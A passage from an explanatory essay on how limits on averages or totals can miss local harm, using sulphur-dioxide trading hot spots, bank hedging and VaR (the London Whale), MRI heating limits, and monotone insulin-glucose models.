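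A regulator can correct this with trading ratios, which in effect cap the sum of the harm instead of the sum of the tons. If the city plant must buy five allowances for every extra ton, the desert plant has to cut five tons, at a cost of $500, to save the city plant $400. The trade no longer pays, and no trade at this ratio can push the harm above 30.

Such ratios require good estimates only of the weights' relative sizes. When Chan and colleagues switched to a study that found fine particles to be about 60 per cent deadlier, the extra damage from trading rose from $2.1 billion to $3.4 billion but stayed at 1.8 per cent of total damage. Uncertainty about how deadly the particles are would therefore hardly affect the ratios. They would be more sensitive to uncertainty about where the wind carries the particles or where people will live in twenty years.

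The market was also a fairly weak test of the cap. Fourteen of the modelled units had installed scrubbers since 1995, at an estimated $247 to $1,702 per ton removed, when an allowance cost about $160. A company minimizing cost would have bought allowances instead. The 1.8 per cent figure therefore describes what this market did under the cap, and other prices or companies more willing to trade could have produced a larger shift without breaking any rule.

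### The search for hot spots

A 1.8 per cent increase in national damage could mask a much larger increase in a single valley. Critics of trading worried about such "hot spots", where a plant buys many allowances and people nearby breathe the extra pollution.

Swift (2000), in *Allowance Trading and SO2 Hot Spots*, studied the programme's first four years and found that trading had minimal, probably beneficial, effects on hot spots. Many of the largest polluters had made the largest cuts, and net transfers between regions made up only 3 per cent of the allowances that plants used. But the programme then required only the 110 dirtiest coal-fired plants to take part, and most western plants joined in 2000. Swift's data therefore predate the entry of most of the western sellers that Chan and colleagues describe.

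In *The Acid Rain Program and Environmental Justice* (2005), the US Environmental Protection Agency used data from the later phase to search for the places most likely to have a problem. It looked for plants that were among the 50 largest emitters, had increased their emissions since 1990, hadn't reduced their emissions per unit of fuel energy, and had a similar plant within 50 kilometres. Only one pair met all the conditions, Homer City and Keystone in Pennsylvania. Together they had increased their emissions by 45,000 tons, or 19 per cent.

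Even so, total emissions within 50 kilometres of the pair had fallen by 30 per cent, mainly because a neighbouring plant, Conemaugh, had installed scrubbers. Within 200 kilometres, they had fallen by 41 per cent. The larger area matters because the particles travel. A study of power plants in Illinois, cited by the EPA staff, found that only about 20 per cent of people's total exposure to a plant's sulphate particles occurred within 50 kilometres, and about half occurred beyond 200.

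A cap on total pollution protects any one place more reliably when the pollution travels farther. When particles spread over hundreds of kilometres, many plants contribute to the air in each town and no single plant dominates. The entries for a given town in the AP2 table are then less unequal, so moving a ton of emissions from one plant to another changes that town's air less. A cap on diesel soot would protect a given street much less reliably, because more of that soot settles near its source.

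The programme's overall benefits far outweighed the harm from trading. EPA staff estimated that by 2010 it would lower fine particles in the eastern United States by an average of about 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre, or about 10 per cent, compared with no programme. The estimated average reduction ranged from 1.2 micrograms for Hispanic people to 1.6 for African Americans, and was the same for people above and below the poverty line. Chan and colleagues estimate that trading raised concentrations by less than 0.5 micrograms in the vast majority of counties. The damage rose by 5 to 10 per cent in most of Maryland and central and eastern Pennsylvania, and by more than 10 per cent in a few counties in West Virginia.

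These findings are compatible because they use different baselines. The EPA staff compared the programme with no programme, or with 1990, while Chan and colleagues compared it with the same total emissions in different places. A town's air can therefore be much cleaner than in 1990 but dirtier than it would have been without trading.

Direct measurements support the broad picture. Average sulphate concentrations at monitoring stations fell by about 30 per cent in all regions of the eastern United States. The coarse variable is unusually well measured, because plants must record their emissions every hour and face automatic penalties if they don't. Evidence about small areas is weaker. The EPA staff's air model divides the country into squares 36 kilometres wide, which are too large to show a hot spot the size of a neighbourhood. The analysis was also written by the office that ran the programme.

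The cap didn't have to protect every town by itself, because each area also had to meet separate air-quality standards, and plants that bought allowances still had to obey local emission limits. Such limits can shrink the range of possible harm. If neither of our two plants may emit more than 6 tons, the city plant can emit between 4 and 6 of the 10 tons, and the harm must be between 26 and 34 instead of between 10 and 50. According to the EPA staff, no area had violated the health standard for sulphur dioxide since at least 2000. But most of the deaths come from fine particles, which have a separate standard that some areas were still failing.

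### Expected costs

The same reasoning applies to risks. An expected cost is a sum over possible outcomes, in which each outcome contributes its probability times its cost. If no cost is negative, no group of outcomes can contribute more than the whole sum. Let X be the cost and a any positive amount. The outcomes that cost a or more contribute at least a × P(X ≥ a), so

P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X] ÷ a

This is Markov's inequality. If the expected cost of running a machine is at most 0.01, the probability of a cost of 100 or more is at most 0.01 ÷ 100 = 0.0001. Applying the rule requires no knowledge of the distribution's shape or the causes of the accidents. No tighter bound is possible from the average alone, because a machine that has a cost of 100 with probability 0.0001, and otherwise no cost, has an expected cost of exactly 0.01.

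The protection disappears if costs can be negative. Suppose a machine causes a loss of 100 on 99 days out of 100 and earns 9,900 on the other day. Its expected cost is zero, which is within the limit of 0.01, yet the chance of a loss of 100 on any given day is 99%.

Even small gains weaken the rule a great deal. If the machine can never earn more than 1, adding 1 to every cost makes them all nonnegative, so Markov's inequality applies to the new costs. The probability of a loss of 100 or more is then at most 1.01 ÷ 101, or 0.01, which is a hundred times the previous limit. A machine that earns 1 on 99 days out of 100 and loses 100 on the other reaches this limit, with an expected cost of exactly 0.01.

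Anyone who writes a safety rule as a limit on expected cost therefore has to decide whether to count benefits as negative costs. Counting them better shows whether the machine is worth having. But frequent small benefits can then offset a serious risk of harm in the sum, so a limit on accidents should count only harm.

### Bets that cancel

Banks have many negative amounts on their books. A trader can hedge a bet that one price will rise by betting that a similar price will fall. If the two prices move together, the gains and losses cancel.

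Suppose a trader holds $10 billion of asset A and has bet against $10 billion of a similar asset, B. The *net* exposure is zero, and the *gross* exposure, which adds the sizes of all the bets regardless of direction, is $20 billion. If both prices fall by 3 per cent, the trader loses $300 million on A and gains $300 million on B. If A falls by 3 per cent and B by only 2, the trader loses $100 million. With $100 billion on each side, the net exposure is still zero, but the trader would lose $1 billion if A fell by 3 per cent and B by 2.

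A limit on net exposure therefore does not limit the possible loss, just as a limit on the average temperature of several rooms does not limit how hot one room can get if the others can be arbitrarily cold.

Most banks use a more refined figure called *value at risk*, or VaR. A daily VaR of $100 million at 95 per cent confidence means that, according to the bank's model, the loss should exceed $100 million on no more than one day in twenty. The model has to estimate how much each price moves and how closely the prices move together, usually from recent history. Let σ be the typical daily movement of each price, as a standard deviation, and ρ the correlation between them, which is 1 if they always move in step and 0 if their movements are unrelated. If the movements follow a bell curve, a hedge with N dollars on each side has

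VaR = 1.645 × N × σ × √(2(1 − ρ))

The table uses a σ of 0.5 per cent.

| Correlation between A and B | VaR with $10 billion on each side | Largest position on each side under a VaR limit of $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $116 million | $8.6 billion |
| 0.9 | $37 million | $27 billion |
| 0.99 | $12 million | $86 billion |
| 0.999 | $3.7 million | $272 billion |
| 1 | zero | no limit |

The position the limit allows depends heavily on the estimated correlation. A trader who believes it is 0.99 may hold $86 billion on each side. If the correlation then falls to 0.9, perhaps because other traders have become nervous about asset A, the VaR rises from $100 million to about $316 million even if the trader's positions don't change. A trader who wants a larger position under a VaR limit will also look for the pairs of assets that have recently moved together most closely, and some of those will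 have done so by chance.

### The London Whale

The Chief Investment Office of JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, was supposed to invest spare cash at low risk. As part of a hedging strategy, it traded credit derivatives, which work like insurance on companies' debts: the buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if a company defaults. When investors start to worry about the companies, the seller loses money and the buyer gains. Bruno Iksil made many of these trades from London, and other traders called him the "London Whale" because his positions were so large.

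A US Senate subcommittee that investigated the losses found that the office wanted to shrink the portfolio's risk at the start of 2012. The usual way to do this would have been to sell existing positions, but the office's traders mostly added new positions in the opposite direction instead. In three months the portfolio roughly tripled, from $51 billion to $157 billion of insured debt.

The two sides did not cancel out. On 10 May 2012, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator, the bank disclosed a loss of about $2 billion since the start of April. The trades had become too large to exit easily, and the loss kept growing as the bank tried to reduce them. FA Magazine's *JPMorgan Cuts Dimon Pay 50%, Says CEO Responsible for Lapses* puts the total at more than $6.2 billion in the first nine months of the year. In January 2013, JPMorgan Chase agreed to orders from two US banking regulators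 to correct its controls.

The portfolio pushed the bank over its VaR limit in January 2012, and at the end of that month the office adopted a new model that cut its reported VaR roughly in half. In May the bank went back to the old model, which raised the office's reported average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

A review by the bank's managers found that the new model ran on spreadsheets, one of which measured how much a rate had changed by mistakenly dividing the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate goes from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent, the change of 0.2 is 9.5 per cent of the average, 2.1, but only 4.8 per cent of the sum, 4.2. The mistake halved the measured changes, and VaR is proportional to them.

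This error would have made even a single unhedged bet look half as risky as it was, so it is unrelated to cancellation. A careful check of the formula would have found it. It mattered because it removed a warning when the portfolio was growing fastest.

A rough calculation suggests that the old model would also have understated the danger. If daily results follow a bell curve, a VaR of $129 million corresponds to a standard deviation of about $78 million a day, or about $1.1 billion over nine months of independent trading days. A loss of $6.2 billion is nearly six times that and should practically never happen. The calculation assumes that the portfolio's risk stayed at its first-quarter average, but the portfolio was growing, so some of the gap reflects its size. Most of the rest comes from assumptions that even a correct spreadsheet would have contained, such as that positions that had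 offset each other would continue to do so and that the bank could sell them at the market price.

According to the Senate subcommittee, the new positions eventually outweighed the ones they were supposed to offset. Part of the loss therefore came from an ordinary one-way bet rather than from failed hedges, and an accurate net figure would have shown that bet.

### When netting is reasonable

Bankers reasonably object that adding up the size of every bet, regardless of direction, can be very misleading. If a dealer buys insurance on a company's debt from one client and sells the same insurance to another, a default costs the dealer nothing as long as both sides pay. Under a strict gross limit, this dealer would count as twice as exposed as a speculator who made only one of the trades. Such a limit might even discourage traders from hedging.

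The strength of the reply depends on why the two positions should move together. Identical contracts move together because their terms require the same payment after the same event. Positions in two different groups of companies are usually expected to move together because their prices have done so in the past, which is much weaker evidence, and that pattern can end within days. Similarly, the EPA staff noted that a pollution increase at one plant is harmless only if another plant makes an equal cut close enough to benefit the same people, and how close that is depends on the pollutant and the weather.

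One can write this down as a bound. Let M be the matched amount, the smaller of the two sides of a hedge, and let δ be the greatest possible difference between the percentage changes in the two prices. Let S be the greatest possible change in either price. Then

loss ≤ net exposure × S + M × δ

A limit on net exposure controls only the first term. That is enough when δ is zero, as for identical contracts with reliable clients, because the second term vanishes. For any δ above zero, the possible loss grows with M, so a limit on size is also needed.

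The simplest repair is to limit gross exposure, since the absolute sizes of positions can't cancel. The loss is then at most the gross exposure times S, which is the pollution bound with dollars in place of tons. This bound doesn't depend on any correlation between prices, but the limit rules out a lot of legitimate business. Suppose the bank can afford to lose at most $1 billion and no price can change by more than 10 per cent. A gross limit of $10 billion keeps the bank safe and allows a balanced hedge of at most $5 billion on each side. If the bank could be sure that the two prices would stay within 1 percentage point of each other, it could safely hold $100 billion on each side, twenty times as much.

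A bank can recover some of this business by netting only identical contracts and applying gross limits to everything else. It can also limit each position separately, as local air standards limit pollution in each area, so that no single position becomes too large to sell. Each exception to the gross limit then depends on a claim that two specific positions will move together, and someone other than the trader who wants the exception should have to check that claim.

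## Whole-body heating limits and local hot spots in MRI scanners

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner sends radio pulses into a patient's body and builds an image from the faint signals that return. The tissue absorbs some of the radio energy as heat. Engineers measure this by the *specific absorption rate*, or SAR, which is the power absorbed per kilogram of tissue. At any point in the body,

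SAR = σE² ÷ ρ

where σ is the tissue's electrical conductivity, E the effective strength of the electric field and ρ the tissue's density.

The coarse variable is the specific absorption rate (SAR) averaged over the whole body. The fine-grained state is the SAR and temperature at every point, and the harm is tissue damage from overheating. Because SAR can't be negative, a limit on the total power absorbed also limits the power absorbed by each part of the body. But that limit is too loose to be useful. A 70-kilogram patient at an average of 2 watts per kilogram absorbs 140 watts, and if all of it went into 10 grams of tissue, the SAR there would be 14,000 watts per kilogram. To get a tighter limit from the average, engineers also need the fact that temperature changes gradually from one place to the next.

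### The limits in the standard

The current safety standard for MRI scanners is IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2022). For ordinary scans with a coil that surrounds the body or head, it allows averages of up to 2 watts per kilogram over the whole body and 3.2 over the head, according to Martinez, Zanovello and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility study of subject‐specific, brain specific‐absorption‐rate maps retrieved from MRI data*. A "first-level controlled" mode allows more heating under closer supervision.

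The SAR limits in the table come from *EMF exposure variation among MRI sequences from pediatric examination protocols*, and the temperature limits come from *First-in-Human Intratumoral Temperature Monitoring During Standard 3 T MRI* (Cho, Bergholz and colleagues, 2026). Both papers relied on earlier editions of the standard.

| Quantity | Normal mode | First-level controlled mode |
|---|---|---|
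| Average SAR of the whole body | 2 W/kg | 4 W/kg |
| SAR in any 10 g of the head or trunk | 10 W/kg | 20 W/kg |
| SAR in any 10 g of the arms or legs | 20 W/kg | 40 W/kg |
| Highest local tissue temperature | 39 °C | 40 °C |
| Rise in core temperature | 0.5 °C | 1 °C |

The SAR limits apply to averages over six minutes, and the average over any ten seconds may be up to twice as high.

The local limits don't apply to every scan. Fiedler, Orzada and colleagues (2025) summarise the current rules in *Real‐time specific absorption rate supervision for a 32‐channel RF transmit system*. With a local coil, which sits close to one part of the body, the scanner must control local SAR. With a volume coil, which surrounds the body or head, it must control whole-body SAR, head SAR, and either local SAR or the average over the exposed part of the body. A manufacturer that chooses the average relies on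 it to protect every smaller spot, but Martinez and colleagues warn that the average can miss hot spots.

### Hot spots beneath a safe average

With a single transmit channel, raising the power increases heating everywhere by the same factor. The ratio between heating in the hottest 10 grams and the body average is therefore fixed for a given coil and patient, as Orzada, Fiedler and colleagues (2020) point out in *Local SAR compression with overestimation control to reduce maximum relative SAR overestimation*. If that ratio is 5, a whole-body limit of 2 watts per kilogram guarantees that local heating stays at or below 10 watts per kilogram.

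Scanners with very strong magnets use shorter radio waves, which make the images uneven. To correct this, engineers use several transmit channels and adjust the strength and timing of each. The channels' electric fields add at every point, and the SAR is proportional to the square of the total field. Suppose each of eight channels alone would produce 1 watt per kilogram at a certain spot. If the fields arrive in step, the total field is eight times as strong as one channel's, and the SAR is 64 watts per kilogram. If their timing is random, the SAR averages 8, and if they cancel, it is zero. The amplifiers send out the same total power in all three cases.

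Orzada and colleagues therefore find no direct relation between whole-body and peak local SAR in such systems. In the 32-channel body array that Fiedler and colleagues use, local SAR always reaches its limit before whole-body SAR does.

Local tissue can overheat even when the whole-body average power and core temperature are both acceptable. Cho and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on sedated pigs breathing on their own. After 30 minutes at 2.5 to 3.7 watts per kilogram, the hot spots were at 41.4 to 48.0 degrees, while core temperature had risen by less than 1 degree. Under the first-level mode limits for people, both coarse measurements would be acceptable, but every hot spot would be too hot. Pigs don't sweat as people do, so the result doesn't show that patients get this hot.

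The IEC standard defines a measure that converts any heat exposure into equivalent minutes at 43 degrees. Each degree below 43 divides the count by four, and each degree above doubles it. Half an hour at 41.4 degrees therefore counts as about 3 minutes, while the same time at 48 degrees counts as 16 hours. According to the standard, doctors have used this measure to predict cell death in heat treatments, but nobody has proven it as a measure of protection.

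### From the average to the peak

In the ten-room office, a limit on the difference between neighbouring rooms turned a bound on the mean into a bound on the hottest room. The same argument works for a continuous strip of tissue. Let T(x) be the temperature at position x, and suppose that for any two positions

|T(x) − T(y)| ≤ L × |x − y|

This is a *Lipschitz bound*. The Lipschitz constant L is now the steepest slope that the temperature can have, in degrees per centimetre.

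Take a strip of length l whose highest temperature, M, occurs at position p. The temperature at any other position x is at least M − L|x − p|. Averaging this over the strip gives

mean ≥ M − L × (average distance from p)

The average distance from p is (p² + (l − p)²) ÷ 2l. It is largest when p is at one end of the strip, where it equals l/2. Therefore

M ≤ mean + Ll/2

If the peak is in the middle, the average distance from it is l/4 and the bound falls to mean + Ll/4. Kovalenko (2017), in *Ostrowski type inequalities for sets and functions of bounded variation*, quotes a theorem from 1937 that covers every position in between. The theorem is sharp, so no better bound is possible from the slope and the mean alone.

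The table shows the highest possible temperature in a strip with a mean of 38 degrees.

| Length of strip | L = 0.1 °C/cm | L = 0.5 °C/cm | L = 5 °C/cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 38.05 °C | 38.25 °C | 40.5 °C |
| 4 cm | 38.2 °C | 39 °C | 48 °C |
| 10 cm | 38.5 °C | 40.5 °C | 63 °C |
| 40 cm | 40 °C | 48 °C | 138 °C |

Guaranteeing that no point exceeds 39 degrees requires knowing the mean temperature of every 4-centimetre stretch if the temperature changes by at most 0.5 degrees per centimetre. If it can change by 5 degrees per centimetre, the stretches must be 4 millimetres long.

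The bound is weaker in three dimensions because a narrow peak takes up very little of a large volume. In a cube with sides of length l, the average distance from a corner is about 0.96l, so the peak can exceed the mean by nearly twice as much as in a strip. For example, a hot spot 10 degrees above its surroundings, with the temperature falling by 5 degrees per centimetre in every direction, raises the average temperature of a 70-litre body by about a thousandth of a degree.

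Some quantities have no finite L. SAR, for example, can jump where two tissues with different conductivities meet. A more general measure is the *modulus of continuity*,

ω(δ) = sup { |T(x) − T(y)| : |x − y| ≤ δ }

which is the largest change possible over any distance up to δ. The same derivation then gives

M ≤ mean + (1/l) ∫₀ˡ ω(t) dt

If ω(t) = Lt, this is the earlier result.

The modulus also helps when measurements have limited resolution. *A generalized Dunkl type modifications of Phillips operators*, a paper on approximating functions, includes an inequality that limits the change over a distance d to at most (d/δ + 1) × ω(δ), where ω(δ) is the largest difference between points within δ of each other. If temperatures within 1 centimetre of each other never differ by more than 0.5 degrees, the peak in a 4-centimetre strip is at most 1.5 degrees above the mean. A Lipschitz bound of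 0.5 degrees per centimetre would give 1 degree. The extra half degree allows for sudden changes over less than a centimetre.

### What smooths the heat

For a neural network, engineers have to compute L from the network itself, but for tissue it comes from the flow of heat. The usual model is the Pennes bioheat equation:

ρc ∂T/∂t = k∇²T − b(T − T_blood) + ρ × SAR + m

The left-hand side is the rate at which a small volume of tissue gains heat, where c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of tissue by one degree. The first term on the right is conduction from hotter places to cooler ones. The second is cooling by blood, the third is heating by the radio waves, and m is the body's own heat production.

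Without any cooling, 10 watts per kilogram would warm tissue by about 0.15 degrees a minute, according to *Radio Frequency Exposure in Military Contexts*, so a rise of 2 degrees would take about 13 minutes. With cooling, the temperature levels off. Suppose that SAR is nowhere above S and varies in only one direction. Once temperatures have settled, the equation limits the slope of the extra heating to

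L = ρS ÷ 2√(kb)

If k is 0.5 watts per metre per degree and b is 2,000 watts per cubic metre per degree, which is plausible for resting muscle, then heating at 10 watts per kilogram produces a temperature slope of at most 1.6 degrees per centimetre. Over 2 centimetres, the peak temperature can be at most 1.6 degrees above the mean.

L, the limit on the temperature slope, is proportional to S, the highest *local* SAR, so it depends on more than the tissue. If local SAR is ten times higher, the temperature can be ten times steeper. With conduction and blood flow, a limit on local SAR therefore also limits the slope, but a limit on the whole-body average does not.

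This is why the standard limits the average power absorbed in every 10 grams of tissue, which would fill a cube with sides of about 2.2 centimetres. A single gram could still absorb 100 watts per kilogram if the other nine absorbed nothing, but conduction evens out temperatures over roughly the width of that cube. In muscle, the calculated influence of a heated layer falls by about two-thirds over 1.6 centimetres.

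Blood flow is the least certain part of the Pennes equation because it varies between tissues and increases as they warm. Cho and colleagues cite work in which the equation predicted temperatures less accurately than a more detailed model of heat transfer.

Direct temperature measurements in people are rare. Cho and colleagues put a temperature probe 8.5 centimetres deep into a tumour in a 68-year-old woman's thigh and scanned her for 59 minutes at a whole-body SAR of 2.27 watts per kilogram. The tumour warmed by about 2 degrees and the skin by just over 3. Both temperatures levelled off below 40 degrees, the local limit for that operating mode. This supports the idea that the body's own cooling limits heating, but the measurements came from two probes in one patient, and the hottest spot may have been somewhere else.

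### Virtual observation points

If the average can't guarantee a local limit, a scanner can instead calculate local SAR everywhere in a computer model of a body. Write s for the list of signals sent to the transmit channels, each a complex number that gives its strength and timing. In the model, the SAR at location r is

SAR(r) = s* Q(r) s

where s* is the conjugate transpose of s, and Q(r) is a square table of numbers, or matrix, with one row and one column for each channel. This is called a *quadratic form*. The diagonal entries give the heating from each channel alone, and the others describe how pairs of channels interfere.

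A detailed model has millions of locations, and the scanner would have to check every one of them continuously. Eichfelder and Gebhardt solved this problem in 2011 with *virtual observation points*, or VOPs, a small set of matrices that together cover all the others. A matrix A *dominates* a matrix Q if s*As is at least as large as s*Qs for every signal s. If A satisfies the limit, so does every location whose matrix A dominates.

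For example, suppose a scanner has two channels, with inputs s₁ and s₂, and the SAR is |s₁ + s₂|² at one location and |s₁ − s₂|² at another. These add up to 2|s₁|² + 2|s₂|². Neither can be negative, so their sum is an upper bound on each. The sum is also a quadratic form, so one matrix can replace the two.

If both channels have strength 1 and are in step, the first location has a SAR of 4 and the second has a SAR of zero. The bound is also 4, so it is exact. If the channels are a quarter of a cycle apart, both locations have a SAR of 2, but the bound is still 4. The scanner then overestimates the heating by a factor of two and may reduce the power unnecessarily.

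One algorithm for choosing which matrices to keep, which Orzada and colleagues build on, goes through the locations one at a time. For each location, it looks for a weighted average of the matrices already kept that, with a small safety margin added, dominates that location's matrix. If it can't find one within a set number of attempts, it keeps the location's matrix too. A failed search therefore adds some computing time but doesn't leave the location unprotected.

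*Effect of subject‐specific head morphometry on specific absorption rate estimates* reports that a compression algorithm reduced 19.7 million matrices for an eight-channel system to as few as 79, with a maximum overestimate of 5 per cent. Across seven head models, the compressed sets contained between 79 and 280 matrices.

That 5 per cent can be misleading, though, because the original method calculates it from the worst case that any signal could cause. If the worst case at a certain power is 20 watts per kilogram, the permitted overestimate is 1 watt per kilogram. A signal that causes 0.5 could then be rated at 1.5, three times its true value. Fiedler and colleagues note that the overestimate for a particular setting can easily reach several hundred per cent.

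Keeping more VOPs reduces this drawback. In simulations of their 32-channel array, Fiedler and colleagues looked for settings that would spread the radio field evenly without exceeding a fixed SAR limit. The error in the field was 73 per cent with 20 VOPs, 35 per cent with 614 and 31 per cent with 1,540. Their monitoring system can check up to 165,000 VOPs in real time on a single graphics card. It recalculates the ten-second and six-minute averages about ten times a second and shuts off the amplifiers if either exceeds its limit.

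The inequality holds for every signal, including those an optimiser chooses. *Optimization of a Locally Shielded 16-Channel Transmit Array for Human Brain MRI* (2026) describes this kind of optimisation for an experimental scanner with a very strong magnet. A program designed radio pulses for imaging the brain, while VOPs kept the peak SAR in any 10 grams at or below 10 watts per kilogram. Within the body model, such a program can't produce a pulse that exceeds the limit.

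But the guarantee also depends on accurate measurements of the signals. *On the measurement errors in SAR supervision introduced by directional couplers* explains that the sensors on the transmit channels don't measure exactly what reaches the coil, so the calculated SAR can be wrong. If every signal is 4 per cent stronger than measured, the true SAR is about 8 per cent higher than calculated.

### Patients who differ from the model

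VOPs cover every location in the body model, but a patient's body differs from the model. Local SAR depends on the patient's build, posture and position in the coil, and on the electrical properties of each tissue. Two people with the same height, weight and whole-body SAR can have hot spots of different sizes in different places.

One remedy is to combine several models before compressing them. *Time‐Division Multiplexing for Parallel Transmission at Ultra‐High Field With Limited RF Channels* describes an experiment in which eight channels switched between two rows of a coil. The researchers pooled the matrices for both rows and for two virtual people, Duke and Ella, and compressed them to 80 VOPs. A signal that stays within the limit at all 80 VOPs is also within the limit for either row in either body.

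Engineers can also add a safety factor for bodies that no model represents. If local SAR in a real patient can be up to 1.5 times the highest value in the models, the limit in the models has to be 10 ÷ 1.5, or about 6.7 watts per kilogram. The factor of 1.5 is hard to justify, however. If researchers test one radio setting on seven heads drawn at random from the population, there is a one in eight chance that an eighth random head has a higher peak than all seven. They would need to test 999 heads to reduce that chance to one in a thousand. A factor based on a few models therefore needs a generous margin above the largest difference observed.

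Measuring each patient would reduce the need for such margins. Martinez and colleagues calculated SAR maps of the brain from the scanner's own images of two healthy volunteers. The scans took about 9 minutes and the calculation nearly 4 more. The maps had a correlation of 0.5 with conventional simulations, so one accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. This is weak evidence for basing a safety limit on the maps, especially since the correlation measures agreement across the whole brain and the limit depends on the hottest spot.

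A conscious patient can also warn staff of overheating. The woman in the tumour study twice reported feeling uncomfortably warm, and the first time staff relieved the discomfort by removing her blanket and head covering. Patients who are sedated or otherwise unable to communicate can't give this warning. According to *MRI Safety for Interventional Radiologists*, the IEC standard restricts patients who can't communicate pain, or whose bodies regulate temperature poorly, to normal mode.

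### Metal implants

A pacemaker or brain stimulator often has a long insulated wire with bare metal at the tip. The wire can pick up the scanner's radio field like an antenna and deliver the energy to the small amount of tissue around the tip, so a slope that is safe to assume for ordinary tissue no longer holds there.

Suppose 10 grams of tissue absorb 0.1 watts, which puts them at the normal-mode limit of 10 watts per kilogram for the head or trunk. As a simplification, suppose also that heat leaves only by conduction into the surrounding tissue, with no cooling by blood, and that the conductivity is the same as before. If the heating is uniform throughout a 10-gram ball, its centre warms by about 1.8 degrees and the steepest temperature gradient is about 0.9 degrees per centimetre.

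Now let a lead deliver the same 0.1 watts through a bare metal sphere with a radius of half a millimetre. The electric field falls with the square of the distance from the sphere, so SAR falls with the fourth power. If no heat escapes along the wire, the tissue at the tip warms by

0.1 ÷ (8πk × radius) ≈ 16 degrees

and the steepest slope is about 94 degrees per centimetre. The SAR averaged over 10 grams is nearly the same in both cases, and the contribution to the whole-body average is less than 0.002 watts per kilogram. Halving the radius of the tip doubles the temperature rise, so for a small enough tip the 10-gram limit provides almost no protection. Blood flow and heat loss along the wire would lower these temperatures.

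Virtual observation points don't account for heating at the tip of an implant's lead if the body model has no implant, because none of the matrices they are derived from describes the tissue there. Engineers could add the implant to the model, but they would also need to know the lead's path, which differs from patient to patient.

*Classification Scheme of Heating Risk during MRI Scans* applies the limits for local coils to large orthopaedic implants, even though the simulated scanner has a whole-body coil, because the metal disturbs the radio field. It allows at most 10 watts per kilogram in any 10 grams of tissue for hip and shoulder implants, and 20 watts per kilogram for knee implants. This is more cautious than relying on the whole-body average, but a limit that suits a broad, smooth hip implant may not suit a thin wire.

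Manufacturers therefore test individual devices and state the conditions under which each can be scanned. Many labels restrict scans to normal mode or set a maximum strength for the radio field. According to the British Institute of Radiology's *MR Safety advice 2022* (2022), the 2022 edition of the IEC standard requires most scanners at the common strengths of 1.5 and 3 tesla to let the operator enter such limits. The 2022 edition also removed an automatic stop that had applied once a patient absorbed the equivalent of an hour at 4 watts per kilogram, though scanners still display a warning at a set total.

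A limit on the radio field is also a coarse bound, but the manufacturer has checked it against the heating of a particular implant. It protects the patient only if the staff know which implant the patient has and enter the limit for that implant.

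## Insulin dosing and monotone models of blood glucose

People with type 1 diabetes can't produce insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood, so they inject it or wear a pump that delivers it. In an automated insulin delivery system, or *artificial pancreas*, a program reads a glucose sensor, predicts the wearer's glucose and sets the pump's dose. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages organs over the years, while too much can drive glucose low enough to cause a coma or death.

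An insulin pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered. *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics* (Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton, 2020) reports that a dose can take up to 90 minutes to start working and stay in the body for more than seven hours. Commercial systems at that time also couldn't deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, so a wearer who received too much insulin had to drink juice or eat something sweet.

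The program must act without knowing exactly what the wearer will eat or how the body will respond. Its designer may know only ranges, such as 4 to 8 units of insulin and 30 to 60 grams of carbohydrate. These ranges are the coarse variable. The fine-grained state is the actual dose and meal and the glucose levels that follow, and the harm is glucose outside a safe range. Knowing whether each input raises or lowers glucose can be enough to bound it, whereas engineers bounding the hottest spot in an MRI scan needed to know how steeply temperature can change.

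### Two harms instead of one

Kushner and colleagues treat blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) as normal. Let the low harm be how far glucose falls below 70 at its lowest point, and the high harm be how far it rises above 180 at its highest.

A function is *monotone* if, for each input, raising that input either never lowers the output or never raises it. Total harm isn't monotone in insulin, because a small dose leaves glucose too high, a medium dose may be right and a large dose makes it too low. But if more insulin always means lower glucose, the harm from low glucose and the harm from high glucose are each monotone. More insulin never reduces the first or increases the second, and more food has the opposite effects.

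The worst case for each harm is then at a corner of the box of possible inputs. The largest dose with the smallest meal gives the lowest glucose, and the smallest dose with the largest meal gives the highest. If glucose is acceptable at both corners, it is acceptable for every combination of dose and meal in the box.

### The sign test

The argument holds only if glucose levels stay in the same order over time, not just in the first minutes after a dose. Angeli and Sontag, in *Monotone Control Systems*, define a system with inputs as monotone if a higher starting state and higher inputs lead to a higher state at every later time. For some variables, "higher" can mean a lower value, as long as the choice is fixed in advance.

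They also give a test that doesn't require solving any equations. Let the state be x₁, x₂, … and let fᵢ be the rate at which xᵢ changes. Give each variable and each input a sign, s = +1 or −1. The system is monotone, under mild technical conditions, exactly when

sᵢsⱼ × ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ ≥ 0 for all i ≠ j

everywhere, and the same holds for the effect of each input on each fᵢ. The derivatives ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ form a table called the *Jacobian*, and this is the sign form of the *Kamke condition*. It works because two ordered trajectories can lose their order only if some variable first becomes equal in both. At that moment the other variables are still in order, so they push the higher trajectory up at least as fast as the lower one. The diagonal entries don't matter, since a variable that is equal in both trajectories has the same effect on itself in both.

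Bergman's *minimal model* of glucose is a simple case. For a patient whose pump follows a fixed plan, one can write it as

dG/dt = −p₁(G − G_b) − XG + m

dX/dt = −p₂X + p₃I

dI/dt = −nI + u

where G is glucose, G_b its resting level, X the current strength of insulin's effect, I the insulin above the background supply, m the glucose arriving from a meal and u the extra insulin from the pump. The other letters are positive constants. X lowers the rate of change of G, while I raises that of X. Give G and m a plus sign and X, I and u a minus sign, and every product is nonnegative. More food and less insulin therefore keep glucose higher at all later times.

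In a healthy person, the pancreas releases more insulin when glucose rises. Including this response in the model would add a link from G to I and break the pattern, so the result depends on leaving it out.

### Two runs instead of a thousand

A version with one-hour steps can be calculated by hand. Each hour, insulin halves, and its effect X becomes half its old value plus 0.05 times the insulin. Glucose starts at 120 mg/dL. Each hour it moves a tenth of the way back to 120 and loses a fraction X to insulin. Each gram of carbohydrate adds 4 mg/dL, half in the first hour and half in the second. These are round numbers, not measurements from a patient. The table shows glucose in mg/dL after two hours and after six.

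| Meal | 4 units | 6 units | 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 g | 198, then 106 | 180, then 78 | 162, then 58 |
| 45 g | 249, then 124 | 228, then 90 | 207, then 65 |
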